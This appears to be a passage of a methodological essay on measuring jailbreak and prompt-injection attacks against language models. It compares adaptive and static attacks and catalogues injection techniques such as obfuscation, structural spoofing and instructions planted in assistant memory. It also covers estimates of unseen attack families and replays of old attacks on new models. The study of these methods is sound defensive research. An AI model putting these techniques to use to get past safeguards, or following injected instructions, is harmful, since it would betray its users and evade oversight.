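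In two comparisons from 2026, adaptive attacks succeeded more often than static ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports tests of seven defences on a small model, Qwen3-4B. The strongest static attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the strongest adaptive attack. The gap was smaller on a Llama model, at 11.5 percentage points.

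*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash with a defence called SafeHarbor. Stored attacks succeeded 9.64% of the time, while the search program AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 93.44% of the time. Stored attacks almost never succeeded against two other recent models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, even without a defence, so Le and colleagues left them out of the static comparison. Two search programs succeeded against those undefended models 16% to 30% of the time.

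Researchers who study image classifiers had already met this problem. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned in 2018 that a defence can look strong only because it disrupts the signal an attacking program follows. Tramèr and colleagues studied adaptive attacks on such defences in 2020. Nasr and colleagues judged in 2025 that tests of language-model defences were worse in this respect than tests of image classifiers had been a decade earlier.

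Testers also have a reason to keep old attacks when a defence gives an automated search poor feedback. Shi and colleagues tried three search methods on eight defences for Gemini 2.0, for 24 pairings in total. In 16 of them, attacks developed against the defended model did at least as well as attacks developed against the undefended one. In the other eight they did worse, probably because the defence gave the search poor feedback without making the model much safer. A tester who used only attacks developed against the defended model would have overrated those defences.

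Automated search fails most of the time against some defences. A simple warning placed after the untrusted text held the strongest search method to a 10.8% success rate against Gemini 2.0 in the calendar scenario. Combining the warning with the training in Gemini 2.5 lowered the rate to 6.2%. Le and colleagues' defence, which adds a new rule after each successful attack, held AutoDAN-Turbo to 17.8% on DeepSeek.

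### Effort, knowledge and provenance

In every comparison, the fresh attacks had advantages besides their source, so these numbers don't establish that search is a better source of attacks than forums. Nasr and colleagues compared one template with a search that used up to 800 queries per scenario. CAISI compared published attacks with those of a team of specialists working on one model. In the Qwen comparison, the static attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a "vulnerable subset" of 40, chosen to save money. The static attacks might also have done better on those 40 cases, so part of the gap may come from the choice of cases.

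Attackers can succeed much more often by trying more times. When CAISI repeated each of five injection tasks 25 times without changing the attacks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Knowing how a defence works can also help a lot. One of the 12 defences, MELON, runs the agent a second time on a dummy task that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Nasr and colleagues' search beat it 76% of the time without being told how it worked, and 95% of the time with the full details.

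Le and colleagues' figures allow a rough check on whether extra tries alone explain why AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded more often than stored attacks. In a run of 100 requests, AutoDAN-Turbo broke the model protected by SafeHarbor on 93, with a median of four rounds, so it succeeded on at least 47 requests within four rounds. Stored attacks succeeded 9.64% of the time. Four tries at that rate could break the model on at most 39% of requests, even if no two successes were on the same request. If the judges were equally strict, adaptation or better attacks must account for the rest of the difference.

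But the count of four rounds understates the effort because it leaves out preparation. AutoDAN-Turbo builds a library of strategies before it starts, and *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this stage took about 60,000 model calls in its own tests.

Whether the confusion matters depends on the claim being tested. A successful attack disproves the worst-case claim, that a determined attacker will not get in, even if the attacker worked harder than the people who wrote the old attacks. Real attackers can work hard too, and Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 on a highly successful attack against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The confusion does matter when a tester is deciding where to spend a budget or which attacks to store for next year's model.

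An equal-effort comparison would test attacks from forums, theory and search on the same target, with the same requests and the same judge. Each source would get the same number of queries and the same information about the defence. Each would also supply two versions of its attacks, one frozen beforehand and one that its authors may revise against the target. Comparing the frozen versions would measure the effect of an attack's source, and comparing frozen with revised versions would measure the effect of adaptation. The comparison would also have to count the effort of developing the attacks, including the hours forum users spend on attempts that fail.

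No single measure of effort is fair to both people and automated search. Nasr and colleagues gave both the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with 800 queries per scenario. But this compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. People make fewer and better attempts, so a limit on queries favours them, while a limit on hours favours the search. A fair report would give success rates under both limits and over several runs, because the search results varied a lot between runs.

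Zhou and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of where an attack comes from. Their system, AutoRedTeamer, keeps a library of attack methods and a record of which combinations have worked. One agent reads recent research papers, writes programs for the attacks it finds or invents, and adds those that pass a trial to the library. Another agent chooses attacks from the library for each request. Against Llama-3.1-70B, the system succeeded 75% of the time with only human-proposed attacks in its library, 78% with only agent-proposed ones, and 82% with both.

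The difference between 75% and 78% is too small to mean much. If the researchers used the same 240 requests as in their main test, it amounts to about seven requests. The labels are also imprecise. The four "human" attacks include the search program PAIR, and the eight "agent" attacks include several that human researchers had published and the agent only programmed. The result is decent evidence that a mixed library beats either half, although the mixed library also contained more attacks. It is weak evidence about which half is better.

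### Where search falls short

Search programs tend to find new wordings rather than new ideas. Nasr and colleagues noticed no strategy among the attacks from their evolutionary search that was completely new to the literature or the internet. Rewarding success also does little to make a program search further once an attack works. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* describes attackers that repeatedly reuse one successful reformulation, and its training method gives the attacker extra reward for strategies that earlier attacks don't already cover. Without such a reward, a thousand generated attacks may test a model's resistance to only a few techniques.

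A search program can also produce attacks that score well with the judge without defeating the defence. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, an attack was supposed to make the target produce a certain phrase. The attacking model raised its score by repeating text many times, which worked because language models tend to echo repetition, so the higher score was not evidence about the defence. For this reason, the researchers checked all their reported attacks by hand, which takes a lot of work when a program produces thousands.

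A better judge inside the loop does not necessarily improve the search. When Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) swapped stronger and weaker judges into one search method in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, the choice of judge did not affect whether any of 25 attempts succeeded, only which attempt the program ranked first. For that method, a weaker judge could guide the search, provided that a separate, more reliable judge decided afterwards which attempts had succeeded.

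A person sometimes writes a better attack than a program does. Zhou and colleagues tested a fixed jailbreak prompt by a well-known expert alongside four earlier automated methods. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the hardest of their four targets, the expert's prompt succeeded 14% of the time and none of the four methods exceeded 5%. On GPT-4o, three of the four automated methods beat the prompt. AutoRedTeamer reached 28% on Claude, but it had the expert's prompt in its library. The choice of program also matters. In Le and colleagues' tests, AutoDAN-Turbo did about twice as well as another program, X-Teaming, on GLM-5.2 and clearly worse on Kimi K3.

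Another objection is that search produces attacks nobody would use. Security researchers have a saying that "real attackers don't compute gradients". Attackers copy a prompt from a forum or persuade the system through conversation, so a developer who spends months on machine-generated gibberish may be neglecting the attacks customers actually face.

The objection has some force against methods that need the target's internals or add strings of random characters, but it is weaker against the searches that did best in these studies. The most successful method against Gemini 2.5 needed only the model's replies and produced attacks in ordinary language. The method that added random characters did worst, with success rates of 4.2% and 0%. Many of the successful injections in Nasr and colleagues' study read like routine office notices, which anyone could have written.

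It is fairer to criticise the conditions of these tests as unrealistic. Shi and colleagues assumed that no rate limits or monitoring would stop the attacker, and that the agent would always retrieve the poisoned text. Their rates are for the model alone, and Google's products have further safeguards. A developer might well notice an account that sends 800 suspicious messages. But an attacker who wants to hijack other people's assistants can practise on their own account, or on a downloaded copy if the model's weights are public, and use only the finished attack on a victim.

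### When the tester is weaker than the target

How well a search program works depends on the model that writes its proposals. Panfilov and colleagues measured this effect by pairing 22 attacking models with 29 targets, in more than 600 combinations. They first removed the attackers' tendency to refuse. They then tested each pair on 50 harmful requests, using up to four search methods that imitate human persuasion. They counted a request as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked, and kept the result from the best method for each pair.

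They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, as a measure of capability. The logit of a proportion p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches out differences near 0 and 1. The capability gap is the logit of the attacker's exam score minus the logit of the target's, so it is negative when the attacker is weaker. For the median target, the fitted line was

logit(ASR) = 1.73 · gap − 0.79.

When the attacker and target are equally capable, the gap is 0 and the predicted success rate is 1/(1 + e^0.79), or about 31%. At a gap of −1 (for example, when the attacker scores 77% on the exam and the target scores 90%), the right-hand side is −2.52 and the rate is about 7%. At a gap of +1, the rate is 72%.

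Suppose a tester with that weaker attacker reports a 7% success rate. If the line holds, an attacker as capable as the target would succeed against the same model about four times as often. A falling success rate from one model generation to the next can also mean that the models have become more capable relative to the attacker. Testers should therefore report which model did the attacking, and ideally how the success rate changes with stronger attackers. If the rate is still rising with the strongest attacker available, the test has not found the highest success rate an attacker could reach against the target.

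The obvious remedy is to attack a model with a copy of itself that no longer refuses. The developer can make such a copy, but an outside evaluator usually can't unless the weights are public. Panfilov and colleagues also recommend retesting deployed systems whenever somebody releases a much stronger open model, since the new model gives every attacker a better tool.

They extended the line to human testers by assuming that a person scores 89.8% on the exam. A target that scores 96% would then be about one unit ahead, and people would succeed 7% of the time. This forecast deserves less trust than the rest because people learn from one success to the next, and exam scores are a poor guide to their skill at manipulation. Even among models, attack success followed scores on the social-science parts of the exam more closely than scores in science and engineering. Near the top of the scale, a few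 faulty exam questions can also change the gap considerably.

The line could also be misleading. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than expected from their exam scores, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the forecast. Newer models tend to be both more capable and better defended, so some of the apparent effect of capability may come from better safety training. Davies found little correlation between capability and resistance. A weak model trained to jailbreak other models could also do much better than expected from its exam score, although the trained attackers available in 2025 often transferred poorly to newer targets.

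This model is also in tension with the theory of mismatched generalisation. Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable targets were harder to break, while Wei and colleagues expected each new skill to create new vulnerabilities. Both can be right, because the four search methods rely mostly on persuasion, which puts a weak attacker at a disadvantage, whereas even a simple program can write a request in a cipher. The cipher works only if the target is capable enough to read it. Tests derived from theory may therefore be the best option for a tester who is weaker than the target. The tester still needs a judge that can read the replies, and Wei and colleagues warn that a model that can't decode them will miss the harmful ones.

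## Estimating how many kinds of attack a set misses

A large attack set can cover few kinds of attack. Agent Security Bench, a public set of prompt injections, has 2,000 templates, while an early set by Greshake and colleagues has 20. In *SoK: PIAtlas*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) sorted both sets by how the injected text works. They found that the 2,000 templates used only two of six broad methods, while the 20 used all six. The larger set repeats the same 400 tool names, so it seems to be about five templates with different tool names filled in.

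To estimate how many kinds of attack a set misses, a tester has to count technique families rather than individual attacks. A family is a group of attacks that work in the same way, even if they are worded differently. Someone has to decide which attacks belong to the same family, and that decision can greatly change the estimate.

### What counts as the same technique

One option is a taxonomy, a list of categories that people write in advance. PIAtlas starts from a simplified account of how a model handles an instruction it finds in a document. The model reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks it against the instructions it already has, weighs the reasons for complying, judges the request in context and chooses a form of response. An attacker can interfere at any of these six steps, for example by encoding the text (obfuscation), imitating the format of a trusted source (structural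 spoofing) or claiming authority in ordinary prose (social engineering). Each step gives one class of attack, and PIAtlas divides the six classes into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques.

Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 4,663 templates from 13 benchmarks with these categories. On a sample of 300 records, its labels agreed closely with one researcher's, with agreement scores of 0.97 out of 1 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. The median template combined three techniques.

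Another option is to let a program find the groups. An encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clustering program then groups texts whose embeddings are close together. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) measures an attacker's diversity by counting the clusters in a sample of 1,000 successful prompts, after discarding any prompt that shares too many word pairs with an earlier one.

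Clustering attacks with a text encoder needs no list of techniques, but encoders respond to subject and vocabulary as well as to technique. When *PIAtlas* compared templates from different benchmarks that used exactly the same techniques, 0.3% of the pairs shared a cluster, against 15% of random pairs. The clusters partly reflected which benchmark a template came from. Instructing the encoder to represent how a prompt is built raised the agreement between clusters and technique labels from 0.36 to 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

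A third approach groups attacks by the skills they draw on, which researchers can look for inside the target model. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, recorded a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes a text) and extracted the main directions in which they varied. Jailbreak families with different wording overlapped substantially on these directions. Choosing training examples to cover the directions also made a model robust with fewer examples than choosing them for varied wording. However, two models had different main directions when they processed the same mathematics problems. If the same is true of attacks, the number of families depends on the target, and a count made on last year's model may be wrong for this year's.

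The 4,663 templates therefore contain 6 classes, 33 techniques or 631 different combinations of techniques. If the clustering program chooses the number of clusters, they also contain 2, 4 or 16 clusters, depending on the encoder. To get 16, the program set aside 81% of the templates as noise. No single one of these numbers is the right count. For a developer, a useful family is probably one in which defending against some of the attacks also stops the rest. Testers could check this by training a model on half of a family and attacking it with the other half.

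### The Good–Turing estimate

Once a tester has grouped the attacks into families, they can use the number of families that appeared only once to estimate the missing mass, the probability that the next successful attack belongs to a family not yet seen. Alan Turing developed the method while working to break the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good forgot the details. The following argument is short, so it may resemble Turing's.

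1. Put the n successful attacks in random order and set the last one aside.
2. Its family is new, compared with the other n − 1 attacks, exactly when that family appears only once among all n.
3. Let f1 be the number of families that appear once. Each contains a single attack, so f1 of the n attacks would have been new if they had come last.
4. Every attack is equally likely to come last, so the probability that the last one is new is f1/n.

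Strictly, this is the missing mass after n − 1 attacks rather than n. Lee and Böhme (2024) show in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* that the resulting bias is at most 2/(n + 1), or about half a percentage point for 400 attacks.

Suppose a tester has 400 successful attacks, and 36 families appear only once among them. The estimated missing mass, which is the probability that the next successful attack comes from a new family, is 36/400, or 9%. If another 18 families appear exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 13%.

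The families seen twice also help to estimate how many families are missing. If a family appears λ times on average in a sample of this size, its chances of appearing never, once and twice are about e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. The square of the second is twice the product of the other two. If all families were equally common, the expected number never seen would therefore be about

f1² / (2·f2),

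where f2 is the number of families seen twice. If some families are more common than others, the true number is higher, so the formula gives a lower bound. Ecologists call the resulting estimate of the total Chao1. In the example, the bound is 36²/(2·18) = 36 unseen families. Together they account for about 9% of successes, so on average each accounts for a quarter of a percent or less.

A related formula forecasts how many new families a larger sample would contain. For the next 100 successes in the example, it gives about eight. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) warns that such forecasts can become unstable once the new sample is larger than the original one, so 400 successes can't support a forecast about the next 4,000.

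All these estimates require the unfiltered record of successful attacks, including duplicates. If a builder has kept only one attack per family, every family appears once and the estimated missing mass is 100%. The cap of five attacks per model and scenario in the 2025 competition set would also distort the counts, as would the filters used to select attacks for a collection.

The estimate depends just as much on how the tester groups attacks into families. If each wording counts as a family, the 400 attacks could well be 400 families seen once each, and the estimate would again be 100%. If the tester sorts them into only six classes, each would probably appear many times, and the estimate would be zero. A missing mass of 9% means little unless the tester also reports what counted as a family.

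An attack that combines techniques can belong to several families. In that case, f1/n estimates the average number of new families per attack, which is higher than the probability that an attack belongs to at least one new family when new families tend to appear together. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) reports that the Good–Turing estimate of risk is substantially too high for this reason in software testing, where one input often reaches several new pieces of code at once.

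### Bugs as undiscovered species

Software testers have used these estimators since *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compared their problem to that of an ecologist who has sampled insects in a rainforest and wants to know how many species the sample missed. A fuzzer feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to see whether any makes it crash. In the paper's main example, each input corresponds to an insect, and the path the input takes through the software's code corresponds to the insect's species.

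Böhme ran a fuzzer on an image-processing library for a week. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths through the code had been taken exactly once, so the estimated probability that the next input would take a new path was 447/63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. By 24 hours the estimate was below 1 in a million. No input had crashed the library, and a crash would have counted as a new path, so these figures were also estimated upper limits on the probability that the next input would cause the first crash. Unlike the rule of three, this method uses the variety of the inputs.

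The estimated number of paths was less reliable. At 12 hours the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, and the Chao1 estimate of the total was about 6,370. After a week the fuzzer had found 5,392, and the estimated total was 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was meant to be a lower bound, but it was apparently almost 18% too high, probably because this fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier ones that took new paths, so its inputs aren't independent random draws.

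The same habit caused an error in the other direction by making a forecast too low. Ten minutes into the run, the fuzzer had reached 70.5% of the library's statements, and Böhme's method predicted it would reach 71.7% after 15 minutes. It reached 83.3%. Most of Böhme's forecasts for later stages were within a percentage point.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses the Good–Turing estimate to account for answers that a language model could give but that don't appear in a small sample. Without this correction, a few similar answers can make the model look more certain than it is. Nobody seems to have published the same calculation for families of jailbreaks or prompt injections. Some of the data needed exist, since the collection released with PIAtlas includes whole streams of competition entries, with success labels where the organisers published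 them.

### When attackers or models change

Both estimates assume that every attack is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, but people who attack language models copy one another. If 63 of the 400 attacks in the example were one person's near-copies, as in the injection competition described earlier, counting them as one attack would raise the estimated missing mass from 9% to about 11%.

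A change in what attackers try is more serious. *PIAtlas* compares the benchmark templates with 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adapt to its defences. Obfuscation appeared in 5% of the benchmark templates and 69% of the competition ones. Structural spoofing was also more common in the competition (76%, against 35% in the benchmarks), as was social engineering (67% against 29%), while role-play and other invented situations were less common (4% against 14%). This is only one competition, and the email setting may explain part of the difference. Most entries also failed, so the figures describe what people tried rather than what worked. Even so, a missing-mass estimate from the benchmarks would be a poor guide to a mix of attacks this different.

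Developers also change the distribution by fixing known weaknesses. Suppose that in the example a developer trains the next model to resist known families that made up 80% of the old successes. Other known families made up 11%, and families the tester has never seen made up 9%. If attackers keep trying the same things, total successes fall by 80%, but 45% of the remaining successes come from the unseen families. Any count of the old model's failures also leaves out attacks that only a new capability makes possible.

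In software testing, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, point out that a fuzzer that learns from its results becomes more likely to find a particular error over time, and they propose estimators that correct for this. A similar correction for human attackers would be much harder, because nobody has a good record of how they decide what to try next.

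### Working through a list of techniques

A tester who distrusts these estimates can instead try every technique on a fixed list. Automated search rarely covers a whole list unless someone designs it to. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines nine kinds of harm with twelve attack strategies, which gives 108 pairings. Its program keeps a tally of the pairings it has tried and directs new attempts towards the neglected ones.

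In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) built a search program around their own taxonomy. For each test scenario, AutoPI tries a known attack and then writes an injection for every sub-technique in the taxonomy. If these fail, it rewrites them using a judge's comments on what went wrong. A technique counts as covered if at least one successful injection uses it. The table compares AutoPI with two other programs on 949 scenarios against the open model Qwen3.6-35B. PIMiner uses a library of strategies it builds beforehand, and Climbing the Hill is an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning.

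| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques covered, of 34 | Average techniques in 98 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full list | 42.9% | 31 | 22.9 |
| AutoPI, rewriting one known attack | 68.2% | 20 | 14.9 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 20.4 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 | 16.5 |

Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as the full AutoPI sweep but covered ten fewer techniques. The success rates are for similar computing budgets, while the coverage figures come from longer runs. Over 99% of Climbing the Hill's successes included a claim of authority. If a developer trained the next model only on those successes, the model might learn little about the other techniques.

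AutoPI covered 31 techniques to PIMiner's 22, but it had an advantage because it writes attacks from the same list that determines its score. When Damianakis and Psounis compared equal numbers of successes, AutoPI's lead shrank from nine techniques to two and a half. They also measured diversity with embeddings, which don't depend on the list. AutoPI and PIMiner roughly tied on one encoder and PIMiner led on the other, but AutoPI led on both in scenarios that the known attack couldn't break. AutoPI's advantage in coverage therefore looks real but smaller than nine techniques.

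The evidence is also limited for more robust models. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, no program broke more than 6 of 97 scenarios. AutoPI covered nine techniques against this model and Climbing the Hill covered seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Damianakis and Psounis have not yet tested whether training on the more varied attacks makes a model safer.

Three of the 34 techniques worked for at least one rival program but never for the AutoPI sweep. The sweep moves on after the first success in each scenario, so it may have stopped before reaching them. Every technique on the list worked against Qwen for at least one program. An empty cell in a coverage table can therefore mean that the tester didn't try hard enough. In a Google DeepMind test that Damianakis and Psounis cite, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the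 attacker had to use one form of structural spoofing.

### Do new jailbreaks reuse old skills?

A list of techniques helps with future attacks only if most of those attacks use techniques already on the list. *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, by Dabas and colleagues, argues that new jailbreaks mostly recombine old skills. They use dictionary learning, which looks for a limited set of components that can be combined, a few at a time, to rebuild each example. According to Damianakis and Psounis's summary of the result, models trained on the same number of attacks resisted unseen ones better when the training attacks covered more skills.

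To test the claim about recombination, a researcher has to split the attacks by date, extract skills from only the older ones, and measure how much of each newer attack those skills account for. Using the newer attacks to choose the skills would make the test circular. A high average would be evidence that most new public jailbreaks have precedents, but weaker evidence about the exceptions. If old skills accounted for 95 of 100 new attacks, the other five might be the ones that mattered most. A test on published jailbreaks also cannot detect a new skill that its inventor kept secret.

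The result also depends on how broadly the researcher defines a skill. *PIAtlas* examined 1,488 categories from 44 earlier classifications, and none required a class beyond its six. This gives only limited support for recombination, because 709 of the categories described something other than how the text is built, such as the attacker's goal, and so didn't belong in any class. The six classes are also very broad, and Damianakis and Psounis drew them up with decades of persuasion tactics and several years of known attacks to look back on. A proposed new attack gets its own class only if it works through a part of the text that none of the six covers. Otherwise it becomes another technique or sub-technique, even if it surprised the people it was used against.

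A set that contains every known technique can still miss most combinations of them, even if attackers never invent another. There are 5,984 ways to choose three techniques from 34, and 374,660 ways to choose three sub-techniques from AutoPI's list of 132. Many of these combinations would make no sense as attacks, and the benchmark templates use a fairly small number of common pairings. But AutoPI asks for only one sub-technique per injection, so its coverage score gives little information about deliberate combinations.

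Some new attacks differ from old ones in where the text goes rather than how it is written. Li and colleagues study assistants that keep notes about their users and reload them in later sessions. An instruction planted in those notes can keep working long after the assistant has closed the page it came from. PIAtlas would put the planted text in an existing class, because its wording may be entirely familiar. Many of the 13 real incidents that Damianakis and Psounis reviewed also combined a plain instruction with an unusual route into or out of the system. A tester who classified only the wording would have found precedents for all of these incidents but not tested the routes that made them work.

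## Replaying old attacks on newer models

A tester can run even an incomplete attack set on each new model and compare the success rates. In the replays published in 2026, some rates rose. A rate can also fall for reasons that have little to do with safety, so a drop isn't necessarily progress.

### Scores across model versions

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) ran the same 726 prompts on two generations of models from four developers. Twenty-six professional red teamers wrote the prompts. Half were text only, and the other half were versions of the same requests with an image. Human raters judged how harmful the answers were. The table gives the attack success rate for the older model, then the newer one.

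| Models | All prompts | Text only | With an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 30% → 26% | 9% → 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 12% → 20% | 5% → 19% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 63% → 60% | 61% → 50% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 31% → 33% | 47% → 35% |

A tester who used only the text prompts would have concluded that GPT-5 was slightly safer than GPT-4o, but the attacks with images worked three times as often on GPT-5 as on GPT-4o.

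Ford and colleagues do not describe removing prompts that failed, which is why the success rates could rise. If they had kept only the attacks that beat Claude Sonnet 3.5, they would have missed at least half of the attacks that beat that model's successor.

Seventeen people rated the first round and twelve the second, so some of the change could come from stricter raters. A statistical model that adjusts for this gives much the same pattern, although it did not fully converge. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright much less often. Users generally want fewer refusals, but answering more often gives a model more chances to say something harmful.

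Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Over Time*, found no steady improvement either. They tested successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen models on stored sentences whose wording had been altered to make a model misclassify them, and with three programs that search for jailbreaks. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks better than the versions before and after it, but did worst on the altered sentences. To see whether safety training could cause such a trade-off, they trained a Qwen2 model on about 20,000 safety examples. It then resisted jailbreaks better but did worse on three of five classification tasks.

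The classification tests were also run every week in early 2024 on the model that OpenAI offered under the general name "gpt-3.5-turbo". The results changed abruptly in mid-February, when OpenAI switched the name to a newer version. A tester who records only the general name may therefore compare results from two different models without knowing it.

The measure a tester chooses can also mislead. Liu and colleagues report a drop rate, (C − R)/C. For jailbreaks, C is the share of plain forbidden requests that a model refuses, and R is the share of disguised ones it refuses. A model that refuses every plain request and 60% of the disguised ones has a drop rate of 40%. A model that refuses 50% of the plain requests and 40% of the disguised ones has a drop rate of only 20%, even though it answers more requests of both kinds than the first.

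Some old ways of disguising harmful requests have almost stopped working. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, the AI4I study mentioned earlier, Franco (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests and later added Fable 5.1. The attacks included static templates, which encode a request, split it up or wrap it in a stock role-play. They also included a persuasion method, which rewrites the request once without seeing the target's response, and tree search, which tries several rewrites, keeps the promising ones and revises them. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models confirmed it.

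| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| Persuasion, one rewrite | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Success rates per attempt exaggerate the contrast between static and adaptive attacks. Each static prompt counts as one attempt, and Franco made six for every request, whereas a whole tree search counts as one attempt. The 80 static successes against Opus 4.8 came from at most 80 of the 7,826 requests (1.0%), which is still only about an eighth of the rate for tree search.

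Attacks can also work without feedback from the target. Against Fable 5.1, a single persuasive rewrite did nearly as well as a search. A stored set of persuasive rewrites might therefore have found a weakness that a set of old encodings would miss.

Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three models and did worst overall, but Franco used a newer attacking model against it, which may account for part of the difference. A better attacker can't easily explain why tree search succeeded about half as often on child-safety requests against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. The ranking also depends on how many judges had to agree. Opus 4.8 would have done worst if one or two had been enough.

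Testers can replay a method instead of its stored output. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 jailbreak methods from papers published between October 2023 and December 2025. Rebuilding a method took 28 minutes on average, and the rebuilt versions' success rates were typically within six percentage points of those originally reported. All 30 were then run on ten models, with the same requests and the same judge. The average success rate was 79% against GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% against GPT-4o and 29.5% against GPT-5.1.

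The average for GPT-5.1 combines success rates ranging from 0%, for six of the 30 methods, to 94%. A tester who picked one method at random would have a one in five chance of seeing no successes. With three randomly picked methods, that chance falls to about one in 200. A method's age was a poor guide to whether it still worked, since one from June 2025 scored 0% and one from October 2024 scored 78%.

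The tree search that Franco used was one of the methods that scored 0% on GPT-5.1. When Fang and colleagues recreated its original test, it succeeded on 86% of requests to GPT-4o. Franco ran it with newer attacking models, and it succeeded 5% to 9% of the time against models from 2026. The tests differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but a search method may become less effective as the model that writes its attacks becomes outdated.

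### A competition and its replay

Dziemian and colleagues published a more detailed replay in March 2026, based on the prompt-injection competition that produced the 63 near-copies mentioned earlier. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. The models acted as agents that used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. In each scenario the attacker controlled one piece of text that the agent read, such as an email or a product review. An attack succeeded if the agent took a specified harmful action and then gave the user a reply that didn't reveal it.

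About 272,000 attempts produced 8,648 successes, or 3.2%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The conditions favoured the attacker, who could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. The organisers had also asked vendors to switch off any extra filters. But attackers had only one turn to influence the agent, and a real attacker might get several.

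Robustness depended more on who had trained a model than on how capable it was. The correlation between attack success rates and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, was −0.31. With only 13 models, a correlation of that size could easily be chance, and even if it is real, it accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Within the Claude family, the more capable models resisted attacks better. The success rate was 0.5% on Opus 4.5, 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% on Haiku 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues attribute most of the differences between models to developers' training methods.

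The researchers sampled up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of a model with a scenario, 2,679 in total. They replayed these on all 13 models and on two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 that doesn't reason before answering. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. These rates are far higher than in the competition because every attack in the set had already worked on at least one model. The ranking also changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly the weakest model in the competition, but several models did about as badly or worse in the replay.

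### The transfer matrix

The results form a transfer matrix, a table with a row for each model that supplied attacks and a column for each model that faced them. If n_i attacks came from model i, the cell in row i and column j is

T_ij = (attacks from model i that succeed on model j) / n_i.

Only 44 attacks in the set had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition. Between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models. Attacks transferred much less well in the other direction. Of the 276 attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, the weakest model in the replay, 0% worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while 25% to 64% worked on less robust models.

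The diagonal of the matrix shows how often attacks worked again on the model they had first beaten. Attacks that had beaten the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time, about as often as those that had beaten much weaker models. The successes against robust models were therefore not just luck.

A model's overall replay score is the average of its column, weighted by the number of attacks in each row, so it depends on which models the attacks came from. Opus 4.5 failed on 2.5% of 2,679 attacks, or about 67. At least 22 of those failures came from the 44 attacks collected from Opus 4.5 itself, so 1.6% of the set produced a third or more of the failures. Opus 4.5 would have scored even better on a set collected only from weaker models.

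Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Copying may also have contributed, since participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another. In four of the five groups of near-copies that worked across several scenarios, a single person had written every attack. If someone found an attack on a weak model, reused it on several others and finally beat Opus 4.5, it would appear in the matrix to transfer from Opus 4.5 to the weaker models, even though it had worked on them first. The sample is also small. A rate of 44% on 44 attacks has a 95% margin of error of about 15 percentage points, even if the attacks are independent.

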